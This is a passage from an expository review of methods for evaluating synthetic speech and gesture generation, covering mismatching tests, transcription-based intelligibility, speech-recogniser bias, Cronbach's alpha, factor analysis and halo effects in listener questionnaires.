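Nagy and colleagues count five of the six original models as having published scores for fit near or above human level. That count is generous to ConvoFusion, whose published score was more than half a point below the human one. The published results still differ greatly from the benchmark results, particularly for RAG-Gesture, which almost matched human motion in its own test but scored at chance in the benchmark.

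In realism, four of the original models were close to human motion, with expected wins of 41% to 46% in the first round, but two of these four showed no detectable fit to the speech. DiffuseStyleGesture was the least realistic of the six and had the best score for fit. Ranking the models by realism would have almost reversed their order for appropriateness.

In HoloGest's own paper, raters gave it 4.47 for fit with the speech and gave DiffuseStyleGesture 3.91. In the benchmark, the two fitted the speech equally well, but HoloGest's motion was far more realistic. HoloGest's higher fit score in its own paper may therefore have come mostly from its better motion.

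The contradictions in the table vary in strength because most teams had to adapt their models to BEAT2. Semantic Gesticulator's team removed the component that selects gestures according to the meaning of the words, so its 57.3% is weak evidence about the published claim on meaning. DiffuseStyleGesture's team converted its motion from another format, which may have made the motion look worse. The AMUSE team had to stitch clips together to cover segments longer than ten seconds. Adaptation affected RAG-Gesture least, because its team had already trained the model on BEAT2 and did not change it.

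A common automatic measure of how well movements align with the beats of speech would not have revealed the problem with RAG-Gesture either. RAG-Gesture scored 0.648 on it, almost the same as human motion at 0.645.

The scores are also not quite on the same scale as those from the GENEA Challenges, because Nagy and colleagues counted a clear preference twice and a slight preference once. Applying this rule to the 2023 responses would raise the human score from 73.6% to 76.7% and SG's from 61.8% to 63.5%. The human scores of about 74% in all three tests are therefore similar partly by coincidence, given the differences in scoring, data and method.

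Seamless was trained on a dataset of recorded conversations rather than on BEAT2. Its score of 75.1% is statistically indistinguishable from the 73.9% for human motion, and it also almost matched human motion for realism. The best systems in the first round were less than halfway from chance to human performance, so the first round no longer represents the state of the art.

Seamless may still be worse than a person in some respects despite their equal scores. The human recordings in BEAT2 are an imperfect standard because they contain tracking errors and some of the speakers gesture much more expressively than others. Nagy and colleagues also warn that the results may not extend to other datasets.

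### Gestures that suit any speech

A mismatching score measures how specific a gesture is to its speech, which is narrower than appropriateness. A figure that makes small, relaxed hand movements suited to almost any sentence would score about 50%, because the gestures would suit the substituted speech just as well, yet viewers might find nothing wrong with it. RAG-Gesture's score therefore shows that raters could not connect its gestures to particular speech, but viewers might still find the gestures suitable.

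The same limitation may give more weight to meaning than to rhythm. Speech and movement have rhythms at several levels, so a series of hand beats can seem well timed with many different sentences. A gesture for "enormous" is much less likely to suit a random one. When researchers swap the audio, well-timed gestures may still match the new rhythm by chance, but gestures that matched the original meaning usually no longer fit. If two systems fit their speech equally well, the one that makes more gestures that convey meaning could then get the higher score.

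However, beats are far more common than meaningful gestures, so they may still influence the results more. When raters in the benchmark gave reasons for their choices, they ticked "fit the rhythm and timing of the speech better" much more often than content, emphasis or emotion, whether they preferred the matched or the mismatched video. In the human recordings, about 59% of the speech segments contained at least one meaningful gesture, so raters had some opportunity to judge meaning. A team testing a system designed for meaningful gestures could choose only segments where such gestures would be expected.

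Another option is to ask separately about rhythm and meaning. In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026), participants first rate silent animations for human-likeness, variety and freedom from errors on seven-point scales. They then hear the speech and rate how well the gestures match its timing and its content. These separate ratings could show that a system's gestures fit the rhythm of the speech but not its meaning, which a single mismatching score cannot show. But they are direct ratings, so lifelike motion could raise both, as it seems to have done in 2020. Asking the same two questions about matched and mismatched videos would measure rhythm and meaning separately while still controlling for motion quality.

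### Voices and their uses

Researchers can test whether gestures suit the speech they accompany by swapping the speech, but a voice has no single context to swap. Listeners can instead judge the same clip for different uses. In *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked 150 native English speakers how suitable voices were for five roles: an AI assistant, a reader, an actor, an animated character and someone speaking spontaneously.

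The researchers chose 30 sentences from narration, casual conversation, emotional dialogue and the kind of information an assistant gives. They generated each sentence with five text-to-speech systems and added a reference recording, making 180 clips. Each listener heard every sentence once and every system several times. For each clip, listeners rated human-likeness and suitability for all five roles on five-point scales. After pilot tests, the researchers asked how "convincing" the voice was in each role, rather than how appropriate it was, because they found this wording clearer.

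The table shows how ratings of human-likeness correlated with ratings of suitability for each role.

| Role | Correlation with human-likeness |
|---|---|
| Actor | 0.47 |
| Spontaneous speaker | 0.40 |
| Reader | 0.38 |
| Animated character | 0.08 |
| AI assistant | −0.44 |

How human a voice sounded moderately predicted how suitable it seemed for acting, conversation and reading. It did not predict suitability for an animated character, and voices that sounded more human tended to seem less suitable for an assistant.

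Two systems illustrate the difference. Kokoro, a small model with steady, rather uniform delivery, did well as a reader and an assistant but poorly in conversation, and listeners found it less human-like. Kyutai-TTS, which its developers trained on unedited conversations, did well as a spontaneous speaker but poorly as an assistant or animated character. Woszczyk and colleagues suggest that people may expect an assistant to sound slightly robotic.

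General quality does not easily explain this reversal, because if listeners had rated the better voice higher in every role, the same system would have scored higher in all five. Listeners also judged the same clips for each role, so comparisons between roles hold the sound constant, somewhat as the gesture comparisons hold the motion constant. When two systems differ within one role, part of the gap may still come from quality.

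A general liking for some clips would push all of a listener's ratings in the same direction, so it is also less likely to explain the negative correlation for assistants than the positive correlations. But the negative correlation is based on only five systems, each with one female voice. Kokoro and Kyutai-TTS may account for much of it, and a different choice of systems could weaken or reverse it. The reference for the assistant role was also another synthetic voice rather than a human one.

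Listeners also preferred different features in different roles. Clips with a wide pitch range tended to seem less suitable for an assistant (a correlation of −0.35). Those with uneven pacing tended to seem more suitable for an animated character (0.43) and less suitable for a reader (about −0.30). Clips with slight irregularities in the voice tended to seem more suitable for spontaneous speech (0.34). A listener could reasonably find such an irregularity lifelike in a chat but count it as a fault in an audiobook.

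Programs that predict mean opinion scores miss these differences. Scores from a newer version of UTMOS and from a similar program, DNSMOS, correlated positively with a voice's suitability for an assistant, at about 0.35. Their correlations with suitability for an actor or a spontaneous speaker were −0.41 or lower. A team that used either program to choose a voice for a film character could end up with one of the least suitable candidates.

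Listeners rated conversational recordings as more human-like than an audiobook and an animated series, although all the recordings were of human speakers. Woszczyk and colleagues think an Irish accent or an older-sounding voice may have lowered the audiobook's ratings, much as a Japanese accent lowered the ratings of real speakers in Onda and colleagues' experiment. The exaggerated delivery in the animated series may also have lowered its ratings, although the role required it.

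Listeners disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.2 for the synthetic voices and 0.44 for the reference recordings. Woszczyk and colleagues take this as a sign that suitability depends heavily on individual expectations. Some listeners may want a brisk assistant and others a chatty one, and averaging their ratings would favour a voice somewhere in between. The clips were isolated sentences, so listeners could not judge whether a voice that suits one line would still suit the character after a whole scene.

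## Intelligibility, rated and tested

Intelligibility is how much of a message a listener can recover. Researchers know which words the voice was meant to say, so they can ask listeners to write down what they hear, count the mistakes, and check any intelligibility ratings against the result. They can't check ratings of whether a voice suits an assistant in this way, because two listeners can disagree about that without either being wrong.

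### Transcription tests

Suppose system A generates the sentence "The boat left the harbour before the storm arrived", and a listener types "The goat left the harbour just before storm arrived". The listener has substituted one word (goat for boat), inserted one (just) and deleted one (the). The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the original sentence

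The original has nine words, so the word error rate is 3/9, or 33%. All three mistakes count equally, although only "goat" changes the meaning much. The rate can exceed 100% if a listener adds many words.

A listener who has transcribed a sentence from system A already knows the words when they hear it from system B. So although all eight listeners rated every clip for naturalness, the speech team cannot have them all transcribe every clip. Each listener should hear a given sentence from only one system.

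Listeners also guess words from context, so someone who half hears "boat" can work it out from "harbour". Semantically unpredictable sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, such as "The green week drank the slow chair", make this much harder. Suppose listeners clearly hear 95% of system A's words and 85% of system B's, and can guess half of the rest from context. The error rates are then 2.5% and 7.5%. Without context they would be 5% and 15%, so the gap between the systems doubles. But nobody has to understand such sentences in daily life, and they are harder to remember long enough to type.

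The 2021 Blizzard Challenge, on Spanish voices, used both kinds of sentence and played each one only once. *VRAIN-UPV MLLP's system for the Blizzard Challenge 2021* (2021), the winning team's own paper, reports that the lowest error rate on the ordinary sentences was 3.0%.

Rhyme tests use single words instead of sentences. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) describes the Diagnostic Rhyme Test, in which a listener hears one word and chooses between two that differ only in their first consonant, such as "veal" and "feel". The results show which sounds a system gets wrong, but a listener who guesses will be right about half the time.

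### Words, effort and accent

A listener asked to rate how intelligible a voice is might consider how many words they understood, how much effort it took, or how strong the accent was. Researchers who study second-language speech call ease of understanding "comprehensibility" and strength of accent "accentedness". In *Foreign accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility, redux*, Munro and Derwing revisit their 1995 experiment, which measured all three separately.

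Ten Mandarin speakers and two Canadians described a cartoon story in English, and the researchers took 36 excerpts, averaging about 11 words each, from the recordings. Eighteen native English speakers wrote down each excerpt after one hearing and rated it from 1 (extremely easy to understand) to 9 (impossible to understand). Four days later they rated the accents from 1 (none) to 9 (very strong).

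The listeners transcribed the Mandarin speakers' excerpts perfectly 53% of the time, and 64% of their comprehensibility ratings were 1, 2 or 3, but their accent ratings were spread fairly evenly from 2 to 8. All 18 listeners perfectly transcribed the same five excerpts, all from Mandarin speakers. The accent ratings for these five also varied widely, and nobody gave any of them a 1. Speech can therefore be heavily accented and still fully intelligible.

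Comprehensibility ratings correlated significantly with transcription scores for 15 of the 18 listeners, but accent ratings did so for only five. Accent may still have made a difference to the other 13. With 29 excerpts, each listener's correlation had to reach about 0.37 to be significant, and many of the transcription scores were 100%. Listeners also made nearly three times as many errors per Mandarin speaker as per Canadian speaker.

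Pease (2016), in *Accentedness, comprehensibility and intelligibility of L2 speech*, repeated the experiment with Arabic speakers. The accent ratings averaged 5.4, yet listeners, who could replay the clips as often as they liked, transcribed 98.8% of the words correctly. The correlation between accent and intelligibility was 0.007, but with so few errors, there was almost no variation in intelligibility for accent to predict. When Pease analysed accent together with grammar and word choice, accent seemed to affect intelligibility.

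Listeners can also transcribe speech perfectly but need effort to understand it. In other work, Munro and Derwing found that second-language speech generally took listeners longer to process. They suggest that this longer processing time is one reason listeners rate some fully intelligible speech as harder to understand.

Listeners can introduce errors into transcripts when their minds wander or when they correct what they hear, for example by writing "two men" when the speaker said "two mans". More than a third of the errors in the 1995 experiment were corrections of this kind or missing function words such as "the". A listener can also write down every word without understanding what the speaker meant, which a comprehension question would reveal.

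### Where ratings and transcripts disagree

Ratings and transcripts are likely to agree when some of the voices are very hard to understand. *Variation and Synthetic Speech*, a 1997 paper on how Motorola's synthesiser handles variation in language, notes that acceptability once depended mostly on intelligibility, because most synthesisers were so hard to understand. It also describes an experiment by Nusbaum and colleagues in which acceptability and intelligibility no longer matched as closely. Listeners rated how acceptable the voices were for services such as film times, and typed isolated words that the voices said. Motorola's synthesisers ranked lower for intelligibility than for acceptability.

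There was a similar split between intelligibility and naturalness in the early Blizzard Challenges. King reports that in 2006 the most intelligible speech came from statistical models and the most natural from systems that joined pieces of recordings. The same pattern appeared in 2008 and lasted for nearly ten years. By 2018 the great majority of systems were about equally intelligible, and in 2020 four were as intelligible as recorded speech.

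Once systems reach that level, a transcription test in a quiet room can no longer separate them, but a harder test might. Ratings collected in quiet would not have predicted the results of two such tests. In 2009 the organisers played the clips through a simulated telephone line, which reduced the intelligibility of synthetic speech more than that of natural speech. The next year they added noise, and one system was more intelligible than natural speech because it imitated how people speak in noisy places.

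Ratings can also mislead when listeners are not native speakers. In *You Sound a Little Tense*, Tuttösi, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested 56 native French speakers, most of whom considered their English good, on pairs of English words that French speakers often confuse, such as "pill" and "peel". Participants heard a sentence once, picked the missing word from four options, and rated the voice's intelligibility on a ten-point scale. In some versions the synthesiser made the target word 1.6 times as long.

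| Target word | Length | Wrong choices | Rated intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vowel, as in "pill" | Normal | 16.9% | 7.63 |
| Short vowel, as in "pill" | Longer | 28.9% | 8.18 |
| Long vowel, as in "peel" | Normal | 60.2% | 7.57 |
| Long vowel, as in "peel" | Longer | 29.5% | 8.18 |

Lengthening the word raised the rating by about 0.6, whether its vowel was long or short. But it halved the errors on words with long vowels and increased errors on words with short vowels by about 70%. These listeners used length to tell the vowels apart, so a drawn-out "pill" sounded like "peel".

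Intelligibility ratings can reflect words that listeners know they missed, but not words they confidently misheard. If the voice says "pill" and a listener clearly hears "peel", the listener has no way of knowing about the error and will reasonably rate the clip as easy to understand.

Tuttösi and colleagues compared two modified voices in sentences with two target words. The first lengthened both words, and the second lengthened only those with long vowels. The first had an error rate of 24.4%, and the second 15.2%. Yet the first got a slightly, but not significantly, higher intelligibility rating (8.06 against 7.83). The unmodified voice had almost the same error rate as the first (24.3%) but a significantly lower rating (7.30).

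Ordinary conversation would probably produce less disagreement, because the researchers chose easily confused words and wrote sentences that gave no clue to the right one. However, names, numbers and street addresses often lack such clues too.

### Speech recognisers in place of listeners

Most researchers now run synthetic speech through a speech recogniser instead of asking people to transcribe it, and calculate the word error rate from the recogniser's transcript. *Pretraining Strategies, Waveform Model Choice, and Acoustic Configurations* (2020) justified this by citing evidence that the output of the IBM recogniser it used correlated well with listeners' transcriptions. The recogniser had a 6% error rate on natural speech, the reference point for the synthetic voices.

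A recogniser is cheap and more consistent than a small panel. In *An Improved Model for Voicing Silent Speech* (2021), two people transcribed the same 40 synthetic clips with error rates of 36.1% and 28.5%. The recogniser's rate was 42.2%, so it made the speech seem less intelligible than it was to either person. This bias varies with the speech and can go in either direction, so it can affect the ranking of systems, which a constant bias would not.

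King expects recognisers to overestimate intelligibility, because modern ones handle accents and mispronunciations very well. They may also use context to transcribe the intended words. But they can greatly underestimate the intelligibility of rare words. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran three recognisers on human and synthetic readings of the same sentences. In the human audiobook recordings, one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words.

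A team that used this recogniser would blame its synthetic voice for many of the recogniser's own errors. Borodin and colleagues therefore also used a stricter count, limited to very rare words that at least one recogniser had caught in the human recording. They counted an error only if all three recognisers missed the word in every synthetic version. The error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.4% for one system and from 13.4% to 4.7% for another. About half of the remaining errors may be harmless differences in spelling, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". They have not yet run a listening test, so the true rate is unknown.

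Recognisers can also rank systems differently from listeners. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) compared programs that disguise a speaker's voice but keep the words. Listeners gave 16,168 responses in a test of how intelligible individual speech sounds were. The table shows the programs' scores on this test and their word error rates from a standard evaluation with a recogniser.

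| Speech | Intelligibility to listeners | Recogniser's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 91.8% | 1.84% |
| Neural Codec | 85.2% | 5.90% |
| ASR-BN | 78.2% | 4.44% |
| McAdams | 72.2% | 9.96% |
| STTTS | 70.4% | 4.31% |

Of the four programs, STTTS had the fewest recogniser errors, but listeners found it the least intelligible. The material may explain part of the disagreement, since the recogniser transcribed whole sentences and could use context to work out unclear sounds. The listeners also heard a current text-to-speech system, Qwen-TTS, which scored 90.2%, close to the original recordings.

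A recogniser also cannot replace every kind of listener. Tuttösi and colleagues gave similar sentences to Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser. It made the most errors (24.5%) on the version that helped the French speakers most, and the fewest (19.4%) when the whole sentence was slower. The difference is only about five words, so the order could be chance, but Whisper showed no sign of the large improvement found in the human listeners.

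Sanchez and King (2025), in *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice*, found that the speech recogniser Whisper made many more errors on speakers with dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by weak speech muscles, even when therapists had rated their articulation as only mildly affected. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that people often still understand what such speakers mean. A recogniser might therefore underestimate the intelligibility of a synthetic voice that keeps some of the character of a dysarthric speaker's voice.

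The error rate alone does not show what went wrong, either. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (Rahman, 2026) warns that a system given Pashto text may speak Urdu instead, and recommends checking the language before interpreting the word error rate. Rahman also found synthetic voices with lower error rates than natural speech, and attributes this to their clean audio, not to better pronunciation. Yang and colleagues add, in their position paper on text-to-speech, that the speech of a system trained to minimise a recogniser's errors tends to become monotonous.

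Running the recogniser on human recordings of the same sentences shows roughly how many errors are its own. Borodin and colleagues found that ignoring every word it misses in those recordings hides real faults in the synthesis. The other two recognisers found synthesis errors on 4% to 6% of those words, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% of the rest. On a small budget, it is better to screen all the clips with the recogniser and have people listen to the disputed words.

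### When a rating is still useful

Ratings are most useful when listeners' transcripts are almost perfect and the team wants to know how hard listeners had to work to understand the speech. The question should then be "How easy was this voice to follow?", and the paper should report the answer as comprehensibility. Listeners can also answer it about a ten-minute passage, which few would be willing to transcribe.

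A rating can also show whether people believe they understand a voice, which may affect whether they keep using it. In a railway announcement or a doctor's instructions, a mishearing that the listener doesn't notice may be worse than an obvious one, because the listener won't ask for a repeat. A claim that a voice is safe for such uses needs evidence from tests in which the people who will hear it, including second-language speakers, transcribe it or answer comprehension questions in realistic noise.

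Some teams show listeners the text while they rate intelligibility. *Learning to Maximize Speech Quality Directly Using MOS Prediction for Neural Text-to-Speech* (2020) did this because listeners without the text might mistake a repeated word for emphasis and would not notice a skipped one. But listeners who can read the sentence know what they should hear, so their ratings mainly measure how closely the speech matches the text. A team can also test whether the speech is clear by asking listeners to transcribe it before showing them the text.

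## Questionnaires with several items

A researcher could split the question "How easy was this voice to follow?" into three: how much effort listening took, how often words were hard to understand, and how clear the individual sounds were. P.85, a standard listening test that ITU (1994) wrote for telephone services such as weather forecasts, uses questions like these. Listeners hear a message, answer questions about the information in it, and then rate the voice. The usual form has eight rating questions, these three and five more on pronunciation, speaking rate, pleasantness, overall quality and whether the voice is acceptable for the service.

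Most psychologists prefer asking several questions to asking one. Averaging the answers reduces the effect of errors, and several questions can cover more of a complex quality. Researchers can also check the answers against each other. If someone reports that listening took no effort but that every other word was hard to understand, either one answer is a mistake or the questions measure different things.

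### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha summarises how consistently people answer the items of a questionnaire. For m items, it is

alpha = m / (m − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more, and alpha approaches 1. By convention, a questionnaire needs an alpha of at least 0.70.

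Suppose one listener rates five clips on three items.

| Clip | Sounds human | Rhythm is right | Pleasant to follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 11.6 |

The item variances add up to 4.8, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 4.8/11.6), or 0.88.

The team could raise this figure but make the questionnaire worse by replacing the second and third items with "sounds like a person" and "sounds like a human being". The listener would probably give nearly the same answer to all three items. If the answers were identical, alpha would be exactly 1, although the questionnaire would contain only one distinct question. Real questionnaires also have near-duplicate items. The SUISQ, a questionnaire about automated telephone services, includes items on whether the system "seemed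 polite" and "seemed courteous", and both count towards the same score.

Alpha also doesn't measure whether raters agree. Suppose a second listener gives clip 5 the answers that the first gave clip 1, clip 4 the answers for clip 2, and so on. Each listener's alpha is 0.88, and so is the alpha for all ten rows together. But the listeners rank the clips in opposite orders, and every clip's total, averaged over the two listeners, is 9. Measuring agreement requires coefficients that compare different people's ratings of the same clip.

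A high alpha doesn't even prove that the items measure one thing. When all items have the same variance and the average correlation between them is r, the formula becomes

alpha = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

A questionnaire might have four items about intelligibility and four about naturalness. If items on the same quality correlate at 0.7 and items on different qualities don't correlate at all, the average correlation is 0.3 and Cronbach's alpha is 0.77. This alpha is above the usual minimum, even though the total score combines two unrelated qualities.

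### Questionnaires for synthetic speech

Factor analysis can reveal when a questionnaire measures a mixture of qualities. It uses the correlations between items to find groups whose ratings rise and fall together, and each group suggests an underlying quality, or factor. The researcher still has to name the factor, and items may group together only because their wording is similar.

The Mean Opinion Scale is a speech questionnaire that shares the abbreviation MOS with the mean opinion score. It typically has seven five-point items, nearly the same as those in P.85. Factor analyses published in 1995 and 2001 found two factors, intelligibility and naturalness.

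Melanie Polkosky and James Lewis revised this questionnaire to make the MOS-R, then ran four more experiments to extend it into the MOS-X, published in 2003. The MOS-X has 15 items: four on intelligibility, four on naturalness, three on prosody (the melody and emphasis of speech) and four on social impression (how the speaker comes across as a person). Polkosky's *Measuring Listener Impressions of Synthetic Speech* (2003) explains that most voices had become quite intelligible, so the older measures missed much of their effect on listeners. She borrowed ideas from speech therapy, where therapists describe how a speech disorder changes people's impression of the speaker. *What Is Speech Usability Anyway?*, an article in the trade magazine Speech Technology, gives the similar reason that two factors did not adequately capture the differences people heard between synthetic voices.

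IBM used the MOS-X to compare its old female voice with a new one released in 2002. The new voice scored substantially higher on all four factors. This is good evidence that the voice had improved, but a single question about overall quality would probably have shown that too. The four scores would have been more useful if only some had risen.

Polkosky also developed the SUISQ, starting with 76 candidate items. She had 862 psychology students listen to recorded calls to one of six automated services. Factor analysis reduced the list to 25 items in four groups, covering whether the system helps callers reach their goals, how polite it is, how its voice sounds, and how wordy it is. The groups' alphas were 0.92, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.69, respectively.

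In a later test, 549 employees of a large company called an automated banking line themselves, and their ratings reproduced most of this structure. Of the 25 items, 23 fell into the expected groups. One exception was "The system's voice was pleasant", which moved from the voice group to the manners group. The alphas were again mostly high, at 0.94, 0.91, 0.78 and 0.71. However, everyone called the same line, so these figures reflect differences between callers and their tasks, not between telephone systems.

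### Godspeed and its successors

The Godspeed questionnaire is for rating robots and other artificial characters. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) reviewed how researchers had measured the five qualities in its title and proposed a short questionnaire for each. Each item is a pair of opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike", and the respondent marks a point between them.

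Bartneck and colleagues reported evidence of reliability and validity from several earlier studies and invited psychologists to develop the questionnaires further. However, *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, credits their 2009 paper with measuring reliability but not with testing validity or factor structure. Without a factor analysis, high alphas for anthropomorphism and animacy cannot show that people distinguish a humanlike robot from a lively one. The two questionnaires also share an item, "artificial" versus "lifelike", so some correlation between their scores is built in.

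In 2010, Chin-Chang Ho and Karl MacDorman tested Godspeed on humanlike characters and found that scores for several of its qualities were strongly correlated. They wrote new items to measure humanness and eeriness separately. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale of 2017 drew on Godspeed's items and on research into how people judge each other. Its developers used factor analysis to identify three qualities, which were warmth, competence and discomfort.

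*The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023) measures how people see a conversational machine as a conversation partner. In earlier work towards the questionnaire, 356 people rated speech systems on 51 items, and the analysis found three dimensions: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility. The HRI Scale Database's review, *Partner Modeling Questionnaire (PMQ)* (2025), credits the 2023 paper with testing factor structure, reliability and validity, but criticises it for not clearly listing the 18 items in the final version.

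Another recent questionnaire, from more than 100 researchers, covers 19 qualities of artificial characters, including believability and coherence. It also has a short version.

### The halo effect

Researchers want strong correlations between items whose scores they plan to add up, but strong correlations between items meant to measure different qualities may be a sign of the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects every answer. A listener who dislikes a voice's metallic tone might also give it low ratings for pronunciation and speaking rate, even if both are fine.

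In *The reliability of the ITU-t p.85 standard* (Vazquez Alvarez and Huckvale, 2002), listeners rated six text-to-speech systems in two sessions. The ratings on the different P.85 scales correlated so strongly that the scales hardly seemed to test different aspects of the systems. Results were similar in both sessions, so the listeners were not answering at random. But each system may have been about equally good or bad in every aspect, and correlations between average scores cannot rule this out.

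Stimuli that are good in one respect and bad in another are more informative. Sityaev, Knill and Burrows (2006), in *Comparison of the ITU-T P.85 Standard to Other Methods*, found such a case among three commercial systems. Fifteen listeners transcribed meaningless sentences and rated ordinary ones for naturalness. About two weeks later, ten listeners, mostly the same people, rated travel directions on the P.85 scales and said whether they liked each voice.

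| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Naturalness (1–10) | 6.0 | 4.5 | lowest |
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Acceptable for uses such as car navigation | 59% | 78% | 51% |
| Listener likes the voice | 62% | 42% | 14% |

System C had the best transcription score and the worst naturalness, yet listeners rated it below system B on the scales for effort, comprehension problems and articulation. These three scales correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.76, and Sityaev and colleagues suggest replacing them with one question.

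C had occasional audio faults that may have made it seem harder to understand than it was, and this halo effect could explain its low ratings. But the ratings and the transcriptions used different material. When listeners typed details from the travel directions, B scored 92% and C 91%, so C had no advantage there that the ratings could have reflected.

The same listeners also judged some qualities separately. They liked A's voice best but considered B more acceptable for a product, a difference that a single general impression would not produce. Sityaev and colleagues also found that the scales for pronunciation, speaking rate and pleasantness did not all vary together, unlike in the 2002 test. They suggest that serious audio faults had lowered every score in the past, and that better voices let listeners attend to finer differences.

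Researchers can also look for a halo in the ratings of a single clip. Everyone who rates the clip hears the same sound, so its quality cannot explain why the listeners who find it most natural also find it easiest to follow. Listeners who give higher ratings in general could produce this pattern, so the researcher should first subtract each listener's average rating on each question. Any remaining correlation suggests a halo, unless some listeners had worse headphones.

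Giving each question to a separate group prevents one answer from influencing another, but raters can still notice qualities they weren't asked about. In the 2020 GENEA Challenge, lifelike motion seems to have raised the ratings of how well the gestures fit the speech, even though a separate group gave those ratings. This is why the organisers later turned to mismatching.

Another option is to ask for the overall impression before raters have seen the detailed questions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* with 90 pairs of texts, most of them unedited answers from language models to the same question. Eight people first rated how similar the two texts were overall, with three ratings per pair. In a second round, they rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately. Meaning correlated with the overall rating at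 0.71 when form was held constant, and form correlated with it at 0.33 when meaning was held constant.

Qiu and colleagues also checked the ratings against a standard automatic measure of textual similarity. The measure correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning but at only 0.14 with those of form, and the second correlation was not significant. If the raters had given one general judgement twice, the two correlations should have been about the same.

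### Five questions about gestures

In October 2026, *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* divided its rating questions between two groups of people. The experiment compared four gesture systems with recorded human motion, using 15 ten-second stretches of speech rich in meaningful gestures. One group of 49 people watched the 75 resulting clips without sound and rated human-likeness, variety and freedom from errors, such as a hand passing through the body. Another group of 52 heard the speech and rated how well the gestures fitted its timing and content.

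The table shows how the average ratings correlated across the 60 computer-generated clips.

| | Variety | Freedom from errors | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Variety | | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Freedom from errors | | | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Timing | | | | 0.97 |

Two questions correlated at 0.73 or more when the same people answered both, and at 0.67 or less when different groups answered them. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would overlap in the questions' meanings. For example, a hand passing through the body is an error, and it also makes the motion less human-like because no real person can do it. The correlations also depend on the choice of clips. Adding the 15 human recordings, which scored highest on all five questions, raised the correlation between human-likeness and timing from 0.65 to 0.81.

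The raters seem to have treated timing and content as nearly the same question. The average ratings for the two correlate at 0.97. If their errors were independent, both sets of averages would need reliabilities of about 0.97, even if timing and content always rose and fell together. It is more likely that raters carried some of their error from one answer to the other.

An automatic measure supports this reading. It estimates how often a system replaces a meaningful gesture with a simple beat of the hand, so it should correlate more strongly with content than with timing, but it correlated with both at 0.39. Timing and content may also be hard to separate in these clips, because a gesture for "enormous" that arrives three words late matches neither the rhythm of the speech nor the word being spoken.

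SemConFlow ranked first of the four systems on every question, and GestureLSM generally came last. SemTalk was generally second and EMAGE third in the silent clips, but they swapped places when raters heard the speech. The experimenters conclude that motion quality and fit to speech are not interchangeable.

The swap weakly supports that conclusion. The study reports no statistical test of the swap, and the two groups had different members, answered different questions, and only one heard the sound, so any of these differences could have caused it. A third group rating human-likeness with the sound on would help separate the effect of the sound from that of the question.

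### When one question is enough

Long forms limit how many stimuli each person can rate. A P.85 session with 28 messages takes about an hour, including instructions and practice. When Sityaev and colleagues tried out layouts for their nine scales, listeners preferred to see six at a time, so the team had to split the test in two. Each listener rated 150 sentences for naturalness but only 30 messages on the longer forms.

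The table uses results from the banking test to compare the full SUISQ with shorter forms and show what the shorter forms lose. It gives the correlation of each score with callers' overall satisfaction.

| Group of items | Alpha: full version | Alpha: two items | Link with satisfaction: 25 items | Link with satisfaction: 9 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
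| Manners | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Long-windedness | 0.71 | 0.47 | −0.27 | −0.28 |

Reducing each group to two items lowered alpha, sharply for long-windedness, so the nine-item version kept three items for that group. Correlations with satisfaction hardly changed. But the items on goals and manners now formed a single group, so the short version is less suitable for finding out which of the two needs work.

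In *Comparison of measures of speech quality for listening tests of text-to-speech systems*, Viswanathan and Viswanathan (2002) compared a single question with a nine-item scale. They concluded that the single question can be a reliable and valid substitute when fatigue is a concern, provided researchers have evidence that it works as well as the longer scale. They continued to work on longer forms and later developed a modified MOS questionnaire in *Measuring speech quality for text-to-speech systems* (2005).

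A team that wants to rank systems can usually spend its money better on listeners than on items. Take clips of similar quality, with a V_true of 0.08 and noise of 0.64 per rating. Suppose 0.40 of the noise comes from the listener's general reaction to the clip, which affects all their answers, and 0.24 is specific to each item. With eight listeners and one item, reliability is 0.50. Five items raise it to

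0.08 / (0.08 + 0.40/8 + 0.24/40) = 0.59

If a clip lasts five seconds and each answer takes three, those eight listeners spend as much time per clip as 20 listeners who answer one item, whose ratings have a reliability of 0.71. The stronger the halo effect, the less the extra items help, because more of the noise is shared across all of a person's answers.

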